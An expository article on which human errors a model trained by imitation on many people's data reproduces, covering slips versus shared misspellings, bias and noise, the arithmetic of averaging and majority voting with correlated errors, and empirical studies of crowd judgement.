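# Random and Systematic Human Error in Models That Imitate Many People

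## What a model copies when it learns from many people

In imitation learning, developers collect records of human behaviour, such as logged steering movements, stored chess games or pages of text, and train a computer model to predict what a person would do in each situation. The model can then act in a person's place. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a rule of behaviour by observing one or more proficient agents, collectively called "the expert". This "expert" is often many people. Large collections can come from thousands or millions of demonstrators, the people whose recorded actions, decisions or writing the model copies. Demonstrators make mistakes, some that differ from person to person and some that most of them make.

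Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the largest case. Developers train them first on an enormous amount of text (pre-training) and then on a smaller set of good examples (supervised fine-tuning). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats both stages as imitation of recorded behaviour. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that such a model mimics a group of people, each with their own abilities, preferences and biases. A flaw in one member of the group can therefore affect the model very differently from a flaw in nearly all of them.

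### From recorded actions to one output

Spelling is a convenient example because everyone has made spelling mistakes and lexicographers have counted them. Suppose developers train a small model on a large collection of English text, and the model only predicts which word a writer would have typed in a gap in a sentence.

The model learns from pairs, each containing a situation and the action a demonstrator took in it. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the example of a person who steers a simulated agent past obstacles with a keyboard while software records the agent's surroundings and the person's choice at every step. In the spelling model, the situation is the sentence around the gap and the action is the word exactly as the writer typed it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain that when a driver turns right at a crossroads, the learner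 receives only "turn right", not how close the driver came to turning left. Similarly, the spelling data doesn't show whether a writer hesitated over a vowel.

The simplest way to fit a model to these pairs, behavioural cloning, treats them as ordinary training data for prediction. For each pair, the training procedure adjusts the model to raise the probability of what the demonstrator did. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this for language models, where the action is the next word or piece of a word. The result is a policy, which by Santana's definition gives every possible action a probability in every situation. If 1,000 writers filled the same gap, 550 with one spelling and 450 with another, the probabilities that best fit the record are 0.55 and 0.45. These form a mixture distribution, the average of the demonstrators' own probabilities weighted by how often each demonstrator appears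 in that situation, so they don't describe any single writer.

The model gives each possible action a probability, and a final rule uses these probabilities to choose one output. Under sampling, the computer draws an action at random in proportion to its probability, so the spelling with probability 0.55 appears about 55 times in 100. Under greedy choice, the computer always takes the most probable action, so that spelling appears every time. A setting called temperature covers the range between these two rules. A typing error with a probability of one in a thousand appears about once in a thousand draws under sampling and never under greedy choice.

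### Slips, personal habits and shared errors

Slips are mistakes that a person makes on one occasion and would often not repeat. Ben Zimmer, then an editor at Oxford University Press, set aside slips such as "languag" and "lanfuage" when he sorted real misspellings in OUPblog's *Tracking the Most Miniscule, Uh, Minuscule of Errors* (2007). TeachingEnglish, a website for language teachers, attributes slips to tiredness, nerves, excitement or some other temporary factor, and contrasts them with a learner's "I buyed a new book", which comes from not knowing the past tense of "buy". The linguist Corder made a similar distinction in 1967. According to the summary of his article in *How Systematic and Random Are Errors and Mistakes in Texts*, errors of knowledge are systematic, while mistakes of performance are mostly accidents.

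An error can be systematic for one person and close to random across a group. Zimmer admits that he sometimes writes "dimunition" for "diminution", perhaps under the influence of "ammunition" and "admonition", even though he knows the word is related to "diminutive". Someone who read only his drafts could learn to expect this misspelling. Across ten thousand writers, it would be rare, because most of the others would have different habitual errors. For a model trained on all the text together, it makes little difference whether a rare spelling came from a lasting confusion or a single typing slip. It would make a difference if Zimmer had written a large share of the text, or if something in the sentence identified him as its writer.

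"Miniscule" is a shared error, one that many demonstrators make in the same situation and in the same direction, which for spelling means with the same wrong letters. The standard spelling is "minuscule", related to "minus", but "miniature", "minimum" and the prefix "mini-" lead writers to use an *i*. OUPblog reports that the nonstandard form made up about 55% of uses of the word in the Oxford English Corpus, a collection of 21st-century texts. Its share was 45% in text that the lexicographers could identify as edited and 73% in unedited text. It has appeared in print since the late 19th century, including in a Harry Potter novel.

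In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish bias from noise by imagining teams of five people at a shooting range, each person firing one shot with the team's rifle. One team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent, so that team is biased. Another team is noisy because its shots scatter all around the bull's-eye. Bias is the average of the errors and noise is their standard deviation. The mean squared error is the sum of their squares.

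Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, explain the parts of noise with a grid that has one row for each judge and one column for each case. Suppose every magistrate in a court rules on the same list of bail applications. Level noise is the variation in how often each magistrate grants bail over the whole list. A magistrate who is harsh in general but lenient towards white-collar defendants adds pattern noise. Occasion noise arises when the same magistrate would decide the same case differently on another day. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, count occasion noise as a part of pattern noise, while slides from the National Academies list it separately, with pattern noise as the biggest of the three.

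Put writers in the rows and words in the columns, and the spelling mistakes find their places:

| Kind of mistake | Example | In one writer's work | Across many writers | Term in *Noise* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | "lanfuage" | Comes and goes | Scattered | Occasion noise |
| Personal habit | "dimunition" | Recurs | Scattered | Pattern noise, or level noise if the writer misspells more words of every sort |
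| Shared error | "miniscule" | Recurs | Piled up on one spelling | Bias |

In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman says "bias" means both an average error and a psychological mechanism inside one person. Wahid and colleagues connect the two senses: a psychological bias produces statistical bias if most people share it, and noise if it takes different forms in different people. Zimmer's two examples fit this. Interference from similar words probably causes both "dimunition" and "miniscule", but the two errors differ in how many people make them.

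The borders between kinds of error are not sharp. Google once listed 593 spellings that people had used when searching for the singer Britney Spears, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *How Google Searches Spell Britney Spears* (2020). The Independent's *Brotney or Buttney?* lists 40,134 tries for "Brittany" and 36,315 for "Brittney", followed by a long tail of odd spellings such as "Brtitney" and "Prietny". The popular versions look like spellings people believed were correct, and the tail looks mostly like typing slips. But nobody can tell from a single misspelling which kind of error it is. A reader of Zimmer's article remarked that U and I are next to each other on the keyboard, so some cases of "miniscule" must be typos. The kind depends on whether the error repeats across occasions and people. Kahneman made the same point to Nesterak about noise, which nobody can identify in any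 one judgment.

### Why error needs an outside standard

A model trained purely by imitation copies answers without learning to grade them, according to *What Broke & Why*. Identifying an error requires a standard: a dictionary for the spelling "miniscule", the result of the game for a chess move, traffic law for a rolling stop, or the facts for a false sentence. Pure imitation uses none of these. In behavioural cloning, the model learns a mapping from situations to actions without an explicit model of reward, which is a score for how good an action is (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Abreu and colleagues define such a score, but they use it to grade the demonstrators and the finished model. Training only reduces the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the demonstrators'.

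The dictionary can also change. When Zimmer wrote, most current dictionaries already listed "miniscule" as a variant, and the *New Oxford American Dictionary* labeled it a "nonstandard spelling". He thought future editions would probably have to reconsider. If the editors had dropped the label overnight, more than half of all uses of the word in the corpus would have stopped being errors, though the text had not changed. A model trained on that text would be identical whether it was trained the day before or the day after, because what makes the spelling wrong is not in the data.

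Behavioural cloning avoids this difficulty by assuming, as Santana says, that the expert acts optimally and that the demonstrations show the correct action for any situation. If that were true, there would be no shared errors. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note a growing recognition that it often isn't true and that flawed experts introduce bias or errors into the dataset. Some newer methods give the expert less influence when the data seems less reliable, so somebody has to judge how reliable it is.

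Without a standard to compare them with, demonstrations show how much people vary but not whether they are right. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a second picture of the shooting range, which shows the backs of the targets, where the bullet holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. The scattered teams are still obvious, but the accurate team and the team with the bent gunsight now look alike because both have tight clusters. Someone who has only the demonstrations is in the same position. They can count how many ways people spell a word and how evenly the spellings divide, but they cannot tell whether the most common spelling is correct.

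A company can measure the variation in its employees' judgements without knowing the correct answers. In what Kahneman calls a noise audit, it gives the same case to employees who ought to be interchangeable and compares their answers. Nesterak recounts from the book that executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the figure was about 55%. Variation of that size proves that some of the answers are wrong. As Sibony says in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, if two doctors give a patient two different diagnoses, at least one of them must be mistaken. But agreement does not prove that anyone is right, a limit that *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* also takes from the book.

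Calling a disagreement an error assumes that the question has one right answer. Some English writers use "colour" and others use "color", and neither group is wrong. Among people who label data for AI systems, some disagreement comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and some comes from personal beliefs and experience. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats the second kind as information worth keeping. The answers used as the standard may also come from people, as they do in the answer keys for tests of machine common sense. When Kejriwal and colleagues audited two such tests, noise in the labels changed estimates of human performance by almost 10% in some cases and estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4%.

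### Which flaws survive

A model that imitates people need not copy all of their errors. *What Broke & Why* states that a model imitating a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator, but this is too strong even for a single demonstrator. A model of one person's judgments can leave out that person's bad days, and Wahid and colleagues repeat a slogan from *Noise*, "the model of you beats you". A model that learns from many demonstrators can exceed that limit by a wide margin.

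Abreu and colleagues used simulated experts to show that a model can be more accurate than the experts it imitates. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, and gave each expert a copy in which every fact had only a 20% chance of being correct. They replaced the other facts with random errors, drawn separately for each expert. Then they trained a small language model on text generated by 100 such experts. When the model always chose the most probable next token, it completed more than 80% of the facts correctly. When they sampled from its unaltered probabilities, accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts. The experts were usually wrong, but in different ways, so the true answer tended to be the most common one even though only about a fifth of them gave it.

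About 45% of uses of the word "minuscule" in the Oxford corpus had the standard spelling, more than double the share of correct answers in that experiment. Greedy choice would still get the word wrong every time, because nearly all the writers who misspelled it did so in the same way. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people outside their field of expertise often share misconceptions, so their errors are usually correlated. Sibony has the same worry about algorithms in general, telling McKinsey Quarterly that they remove noise but may themselves be the products of biased human judgments.

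Which human flaws a model keeps when it imitates many people must depend partly on how often people make the same mistake and partly on the rule that picks the output. It also depends on the choice of data and on what the situation reveals about the person acting in it. With the Oxford figures, a model run with greedy choice would always write "minuscule" if trained only on edited text and "miniscule" if trained only on unedited text. Under sampling, either model would produce both spellings.

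## The arithmetic of averaging and voting

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority of fallible voters reaches the right verdict. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that visitors to a country fair had collectively guessed the weight of an ox almost exactly. A group can average its answers when they are numbers, such as weights or steering angles, and vote when they are separate options, such as spellings. Greedy choice resembles a vote because it selects the action that the demonstrators took most often. Both averaging and voting cancel errors, but under different conditions.

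### The error of an average

Suppose N judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error has two parts. One is a bias, b, which is the same for every judge and every question. The other varies across judges and questions, averages zero, and has variance s², so s is its typical size. For any two judges, these varying parts have correlation r. If r is 0, knowing that one judge guessed too high doesn't help predict another judge's error. If r is 1, all the judges miss by the same amount.

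The error of the group's average is b plus the average of the N varying parts. Because the varying parts have mean zero, the expected square of this error is b² plus the variance of their average. To find that variance, square the sum of the N parts and divide by N². The squared sum contains N products of a judge's part with itself, each worth s² on average, and N(N − 1) products of two different judges' parts, each worth rs². The result is:

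expected squared error = b² + [Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²]/N² = b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

In his slides *Leveraging Diversity*, Scott Page writes the same quantity as squared bias, plus the variance divided by the number of judges, plus a covariance term. The covariance here is rs². In machine learning, where engineers average the outputs of several models, *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) credits this three-part formula to Ueda and Nakano (1996).

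If every judge has the same bias of 3, and their varying errors have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.2 with each other, one judge has an expected squared error of 9 + 100 = 109. The average of 100 judges has an expected squared error of 9 + 100 × (0.2 + 0.008) = 29.8. This would fall to 1 if the judges were unbiased and their errors independent.

| Number of judges | No bias, independent | No bias, r = 0.2 | Bias of 3, independent | Bias of 3, r = 0.2 |
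|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 109 | 109 |
| 10 | 10 | 28 | 19 | 37 |
| 100 | 1 | 20.8 | 10 | 29.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 20.1 | 9.1 | 29.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 20 | 9 | 29 |

Adding judges shrinks only the last term of the formula, s²(1 − r)/N. In the right-hand column, the first ten judges remove most of the error that adding judges can remove, and going from 100 judges to 1,000 removes less than one point of the remaining 29.8. Here a correlation of only 0.2 adds 20 points of error, more than the 9 points from bias.

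The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats the best case for averaging as a jury theorem. If estimates are independent and correct in expectation, their average converges to the truth by the law of large numbers. The entry calls the assumption of no bias both essential and suspicious.

### How many independent judges a group is worth

The variance of the group's average is s²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. For n independent judges it would be s²/n. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets the two equal and solves for n, which gives the effective number of judges:

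effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

For 100 judges with a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent judges is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. The whole hundred are therefore about as accurate together as five independent judges with the same bias. The divisor, 1 + (N − 1)r, comes from survey sampling, where statisticians call it the design effect. A pollster who interviews ten people in one street learns less than one who interviews ten people in ten towns, because neighbours tend to resemble each other.

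However large the group, its effective number stays below 1/r, which is 5 in this example. At a correlation of 0.1 the ceiling is 10, and *Odds Law* (2026) notes that a committee of a thousand then does about as well as ten independent voters, measured by how tightly its vote share concentrates. The formula also applies to machines. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) covers nine AI models that graded the same items, and two effective votes from nine models correspond to an average correlation of about 0.44. The study counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, so any mistake that most annotators made would have been treated as the correct answer.

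Negative correlation between judges would help, since one judge's overestimate would tend to offset another's underestimate, but a large group can have only a little of it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that if every pair of N judges has the same correlation, that correlation cannot be below −1/(N − 1). This limit is −1 for two judges and about −0.01 for a hundred.

The effective number does not include b. If five independent judges all read the same miscalibrated scale, the effective number is still five, but the scale's error remains in their average.

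### Page's diversity prediction theorem

The guesses at Galton's fair ranged from below 900 pounds to above 1,500, according to Laan, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2017), in *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong*, and their average was within about a pound of the true weight. Page uses the case to illustrate what he calls the diversity prediction theorem. Write T for the truth, x for each person's guess and c for the average guess. Then:

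(c − T)² = average of (x − T)² − average of (x − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is the variance of the guesses around their average. For the ox, Page gives 0.6 = 2,956.0 − 2,955.4. The typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, and the crowd's average was off by less than one.

The proof starts by splitting each guess's error, x − T, into (x − c) + (c − T). Its square is (x − c)² + (c − T)² + 2(x − c)(c − T). When this is averaged over all the guesses, the last term disappears, because the guesses' deviations from their own average add up to zero. The remaining terms can be rearranged into the theorem. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same proof for weighted averages. In machine learning the result is called the "ambiguity decomposition" and dates from a 1994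 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby.

Since diversity is never negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. This is true for any set of guesses, with no assumption about independence or competence. But it doesn't follow that the crowd's error is small, or that a more diverse crowd does better. Suppose the truth is 100 and there are two guessers:

| Guesses | Average squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
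|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 120 and 140 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 110 and 150 | 1,300 | 400 | 900 |

The first two crowds are equally diverse, but one is exactly right and the other is 30 off. The third is four times as diverse as the second but no more accurate, because moving the guesses apart raised the average error and the diversity by the same amount. Both terms depend on the same guesses, so changing one may also change the other. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* likewise cautions that more diversity lowers the expected error of averaged models only if bias and variance stay fixed.

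The theorem agrees with the earlier formula. For the 100 judges with a bias of 3, the expected average squared error is b² + s² = 109, and the expected diversity is s²(1 − r)(1 − 1/N) = 79.2. The difference is 29.8, as before. The diversity term does not include the bias b. If b were 30 instead of 3, the guesses would be just as spread out, but the crowd's expected squared error would be 920.8. An observer who has the guesses but not the truth can therefore calculate the diversity, but not the average squared error or the crowd's squared error.

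The identity also holds only for squared error and an ordinary average. Laan and colleagues note that if the penalty is the distance from the truth, the average guess is still at least as good as the typical member's guess. With other penalties it can be worse. For example, if only an exact guess wins a prize, the truth is 90, and the guesses are 90 and 110, then the average, 100, wins nothing, while a guesser picked at random wins half the time.

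### Majority votes

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a majority vote between two answers, one of them right. It assumes that the votes are independent and that every voter has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, then among groups with an odd number of voters, a larger group is more likely to choose the right answer, and its probability of doing so approaches 1 as the group grows.

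With three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in 43.2%, so the majority is right in 64.8%. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. By the law of large numbers, the share of right votes settles near 60% as voters are added, so chance is very unlikely to push it below half. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the share settles near 40%, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

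The voters need not be equally good. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that as a group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 if the voters' average competence is above one half and 0 if it is below. In a small group, the average can be misleading. In one of their examples, three of five voters are right 80% of the time and the other two are never right. Average competence is 48%, but the majority is right 51.2% of the time, because that is how often the three good voters are all right together.

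The squared error of a group's average is never larger than the average squared error of its members, but a group that votes can do much worse than its members, as the fall from 40% to 2% shows. Scatter among the voters is then useful, because a voter picked at random is sometimes right. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* makes the general point that variance can reduce the error when answers are either right or wrong. "Minuscule" was such a case, because sampling would sometimes produce the standard spelling and greedy choice never would.

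Voting also has no formula as simple as the one for averaging. *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) uses covariance to state the exact role of diversity when models output numbers, but calls that role an open research issue when they output labels.

### More than two options

With many options, the right answer can win without a majority. List and Goodin proved in 2001 that in a large enough group, the option with the most votes is almost certain to be right if voters are independent and alike and each is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia stresses that each voter's probability of being right can be below one half.

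Suppose 30 voters out of 100 choose the right answer and the other 70 spread evenly over ten wrong ones. Each wrong answer gets 7 votes, so the right one wins by 23. Now suppose 35 of the 70 choose the same wrong answer. That answer wins by 35 to 30, although the voters are still 30% accurate and only the distribution of wrong votes has changed. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a paper on groups of small language models, makes the same point about open-ended tasks, where predicting a group's accuracy requires accounting for how dispersed the errors are as well as how frequent. The errors of Abreu and colleagues' simulated experts were dispersed, as in the first case, so the right answers could win.

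Laan and colleagues go further and propose adding wrong options on purpose. In their model, some voters know the answer and the rest guess at random. With 10% experts and two options, 55% of votes are right on average and 45% are wrong. They then add eight irrelevant options and discard every vote for them. The guessers now spread over ten options, so on average 19% of all votes go to the right answer and 9% to the original wrong one. The right answer still leads by 10 percentage points, but discarding most of the guesses leaves far less random variation that could overturn that lead. For 101 voters, the chance of a correct result rises from about 84% to about 97%. They offer this as a thought experiment, and it depends on the uninformed voters guessing at random. If those voters all shared a misconception, the extra options would not attract them.

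### Shared errors on one question and on many

An error that people share can count as either bias or correlation, although the two look like separate problems in the formula. Laan and colleagues imagine a class of schoolchildren who all learned which mushrooms to eat from one textbook. If the book wrongly lists a mushroom as safe, nearly every child will call it safe too, so the class has a bias on that question. Over all the mushrooms in the book, the children may have no general tendency to call things safe. But they get the same mushrooms right and wrong, so comparing their answers over the whole book shows a correlation.

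The same change of viewpoint works with the numbers used above. A correlation of 0.2 and a variance of 100 result if each question pushes all the judges together by an amount with variance 20, and each judge then adds an independent private error with variance 80. Suppose half the questions push everybody up by about 7.5 and the other half push everybody down by about 1.5, so the overall bias is 3. The average of 100 judges then has an expected squared error of about 57 on a question with an upward push, nearly all of it from the push, and about 3 on a question with a downward push. The average over all questions is again 29.8. Within a single question, the push is fixed and counts as bias, and the judges' remaining errors are uncorrelated.

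Whether a shared error counts as bias or correlation therefore depends on which set of questions is meant. When an imitation learner picks an action in one situation, the bias in that situation determines whether the demonstrators' errors cancel. To describe how a group of demonstrators performs in general, researchers need the correlation, which they can measure by giving many people the same questions.

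The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against inferring that votes are statistically independent just because the voters didn't influence each other, as in a secret ballot. Voters who never confer may still have heard the same witness, share a language and a method, or be sitting in the same hot room. Each of these common causes makes it more likely that when one voter is wrong, another is too.

### Jury theorems for dependent votes

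Several theorists have tried to reach Condorcet's conclusion without assuming that voters are independent. In 1992, Ladha described the dependence through correlations between pairs of voters. If each voter is right with probability p, the share of right votes has variance p(1 − p)(r + (1 − r)/N), where r is the average correlation. This is the earlier expression with p(1 − p) in place of s². If r approaches zero as the group grows, the variance does too. The share of right votes then approaches p, so the majority in a large group is almost always right when p is above one half. In 1995, Ladha also proved a theorem in which more independence leads to better majority decisions.

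When r stays above zero, the correlation alone does not determine how accurate the majority is. *Cognitive Cells* treats a correlated group as roughly equivalent to a Condorcet jury with the effective number of voters. By this estimate, 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2, are equivalent to a jury of about five, which would be right about 68% of the time. *The Phases of Hierarchy* shows that this can be far off. In its example, the same 101 voters all copy a single vote on a randomly chosen fifth of questions and vote independently on the rest. The correlation is still 0.2, but the majority is right on 60% of the copied questions and 98% of the others, or about 90% overall.

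The majority's accuracy can also be far below 68%. Suppose voters are right 82% of the time on half the questions and 38% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 60% and the correlation is still about 0.2. A majority vote of 101 is right on almost all of the first half and almost none of the second, so its accuracy is about 50%, lower than a single voter's 60%.

*Odds Law* gives the general rule. Let p(S) be the probability that a voter is right in situation S, where S includes everything that affects all the voters together. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. Situations in which voters are right 51% of the time are eventually safe, and those in which they are right 49% of the time are eventually lost. The rule explains the different outcomes in the following table, where every voter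 is right 60% of the time overall:

| How the votes depend on each other | Correlation | Accuracy of a very large majority |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 100% |
| Each voter copies a leader 10% of the time | 0.01 | 100% |
| Each voter copies a leader 20% of the time | 0.04 | 60% |
| All voters copy one vote on a fifth of questions | 0.2 | 92% |
| Half the questions easy (82%), half hard (38%) | 0.2 | 50% |
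| A fifth of questions known to all, just under half right on the rest | 0.17 | 20% |

The rows with a leader use a 1989 model by Boland, Proschan and Tong. The leader is also right 60% of the time. When the leader is wrong and followers copy 10% of the time, each follower is still right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, so the majority of a large group overrules the leader. If they copy 20% of the time, this drops to 48%, and the group becomes exactly as reliable as its leader. The switch happens when followers copy one sixth of the time. The correlation in the 20% row is 0.04, much smaller than in the next row, where the majority does far better.

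The last row shows the worst possible arrangement of votes, which Laan and colleagues take from work by Kuncheva and others. Correct votes are wasted on questions where they fall just short of a majority. If voters get a fraction p of the questions right on average, the majority can be right on a fraction as low as 2p − 1. That is half the questions when individuals are right 75% of the time, and a fifth when they are right 60% of the time.

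Dietrich and Spiekermann, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, argue that dependence between votes puts Condorcet's two assumptions, independence and competence, in conflict. Votes are plausibly independent only once all their common causes are fixed, such as the evidence that everyone saw. But in some cases that evidence is misleading, and most voters are then probably wrong. Their 2013 theorem therefore uses weaker assumptions. Votes must be independent once the common causes are fixed, and competence must tend to be high, meaning that it is 0.5 plus any given amount at least as often as it is 0.5 minus that amount. Under these conditions a larger group is still more reliable, but its accuracy levels off at the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

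The row in which everyone copies one vote on a fifth of questions meets their condition. In 12% of cases competence is 1, in 8% it is 0, and in the remaining 80% it is 0.6, so accuracy rises with group size and levels off at 92%. The row with easy and hard questions does not meet the condition, because competence is often 0.38 and never 0.62. Accuracy in that row falls from 60% with one voter to 50% with a very large group.

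## How often people make the same mistake

The formulas for averages and votes depend on how much people's errors overlap, which can only be learned from data. The best-known case, the ox at the fair, covers a single question. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, used guesses from a contest in Plymouth, where competitors wrote on cards what the ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Some were butchers and farmers, while others probably followed "their own fancies". Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible cards, which left 787. He gave the middle guess as 1,207 pounds and the true weight as 1,198.

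Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found small mistakes in both figures. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, the middle guess was 1,208 and the mean was exactly 1,197. The standard deviation was about 62 pounds, a little more than the 54 in Page's version. Even without a shared bias, the mean of 787 independent guesses with that spread would typically miss by about 2 pounds, so the exact match took some luck. Still, any shared bias was probably no more than a few pounds.

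The same crowd would have given the wrong answer in a vote on whether the ox weighed more than 1,200 pounds, because more than half guessed above that. Only one competitor guessed the correct weight of 1,197 pounds. That card was 353rd in Galton's ranking, so 352 people guessed too low and 434 too high. The mean was still correct because the low guesses missed by more, on average, than the high ones.

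### Football bets

Bettors on American football answer a question of this kind every week. They bet on whether the stronger team, the favourite, will win by more than the point spread, which is the margin bookmakers expect. Bookmakers try to set the spread so that the favourite has an even chance of beating it. In one example from Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, bettors had to say whether the New England Patriots would beat the Pittsburgh Steelers by more than 6.5 points.

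In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had football fans bet more than $20,000 over an NFL season. The researchers had raised the point spreads so that favourites would usually fail to beat them. The fans chose the favourite 89% of the time, according to the press release *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010). When the researchers warned bettors that the spreads were too high, the figure fell only to 83%. The bias grew over the season, even as the fans gained experience.

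One of the researchers explains on Data Colada that bettors form a first impression by ignoring the spread and answering an easier question, which team will win. The answer is usually the favourite, and people rarely talk themselves out of a first impression. In a contest at the Wharton business school covering 239 games, all of his colleagues also picked significantly more favourites than underdogs. Levitt (2002) studied the prices and amounts of real bets over an NFL season and found that bookmakers made larger profits by exploiting bettors' biases than they could have by matching buyers with sellers.

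The bias disappeared when fans estimated the difference in points between the two teams instead of betting against a spread. So the fans knew enough about football but used that knowledge poorly when they bet against the spread. A model trained on their bets would learn the bias towards favourites, while a model trained on their estimated margins would not.

### Three people wrong at once

The ox and the football season are two selected cases. To find out how often people are wrong about the same items in general, researchers need many people who have judged the same large set of items. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) uses three existing collections of such judgments. In the first, people labelled images. In the second, they judged which emotion an actor was portraying in a short clip. The third contains forecasts of world events from the Good Judgment Project,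 a forecasting tournament. For each collection, the paper compares how often three people were all wrong, or all right, with how often this would happen if their errors were independent.

| Task | People | Items | All three wrong | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling images | 2,571 | 10,000 | 39 times as often as independence predicts | 1.8–2.6 percentage points more often |
| Judging emotions | 2,442 | 7,442 | 2.7 times as often | 11–14 points more often |
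| Forecasting | 6,608 | 497 | 2.7 times as often | 5–9 points more often |

Both columns reflect the same fact. When errors pile up on the same items, more items have three wrong answers and more have none.

The multiple can be much larger on easy tasks, so the 39 for images doesn't mean that people who label images share more of their errors than forecasters do. If each person is wrong with probability q, three people are all wrong with probability q³ when their errors are independent and q when they always err together. The multiple therefore cannot exceed 1/q², which is 400 when people are wrong 5% of the time but only about 6 when they are wrong 40% of the time.

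Choosing more accurate people helps less than it would if people made mistakes independently. Beaumaster and Schrater ranked people on a random half of the items and scored them on the other half. Under independence, the rate of three wrong answers would fall by a factor of 2.7 to 46 from the least to the most accurate group, depending on the task and the group. It actually fell by a factor of 1.6 to 3.8.

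Among the most accurate tenth of forecasters, three people were all wrong on 2.95% of questions. If their errors were independent, with each person wrong about 11% of the time, this would happen on only 0.15% of questions. When one of these forecasters missed a question, two others also missed it roughly a quarter of the time, instead of about one time in 75. Three of the best forecasters were therefore all wrong about as often as 1.6 independent ones would be. The overlap also has a benefit, since three forecasters from the top third were all right on 64.5% of questions, compared with the 55.5% expected if they were independent.

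Beaumaster and Schrater chose these analyses after seeing the data, so the exact multiples are less reliable than the general pattern, which appears in all three collections. The counts also include cases where three people gave three different wrong answers, and the right answer can still win a vote when errors are scattered like this.

Correlation between pairs of people is the more common measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick for a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among members of a crowd. With correlations in that range, the effective number of judges levels off between 3 and 10, however many people take part.

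### What question difficulty explains

A mix of easy and hard questions is enough to correlate people's errors and can account for large multiples like these. Suppose people are wrong 10% of the time overall, and that on any given question their errors are independent. If all questions are equally hard, three people are all wrong on 0.1% of them. But if the error rate is 55% on a tenth of the questions and 5% on the rest, all three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, or about 1.7%. Beaumaster and Schrater prove that uneven difficulty always raises the rate at which everyone is wrong. They took the idea from software engineering, where separately written versions of a program fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

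Such a multiple, like a correlation, does not determine how well a large group will do. The table below adds a third case, in which 40% of people answer each of a fifth of the questions incorrectly and 2.5% answer each of the rest incorrectly. The last column assumes that each question has two possible answers.

| Questions | One person wrong | Three people all wrong | Multiple of independence | Very large majority wrong |
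|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 10% | 0.1% | 1 | 0% |
| A tenth hard (55% wrong), the rest easy | 10% | 1.7% | 17 | 10% |
| A fifth hard (40% wrong), the rest easy | 10% | 1.3% | 13 | 0% |

The last two rows have similar multiples, but a majority vote among many people gives the wrong answer only in the row where the hard questions mislead more than half of the people.

In these analyses, an item is "difficult" if many people got it wrong, whatever the reason. If someone ran the same analysis on the football bets, games with inflated spreads would count as difficult, although the only hard part was resisting a first impression.

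### Heuristics, missing information and teaching

People who never meet still tend to rely on similar information and process it in similar ways, as *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes in its review of crowd judgment. The football bets are an example of similar processing, because the fans used a common heuristic, a mental shortcut that uses an easier question to answer a hard one.

Missing information can have the same effect. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime that they were unlikely to be able to answer exactly but could guess at. Before any student had seen another's answer, the middle guess was too low on all six questions, and on three of them it was less than half the true figure. For example, the border between Switzerland and Italy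 is 734 kilometres long, and the middle guess was 300. Many students had trouble finding the right order of magnitude.

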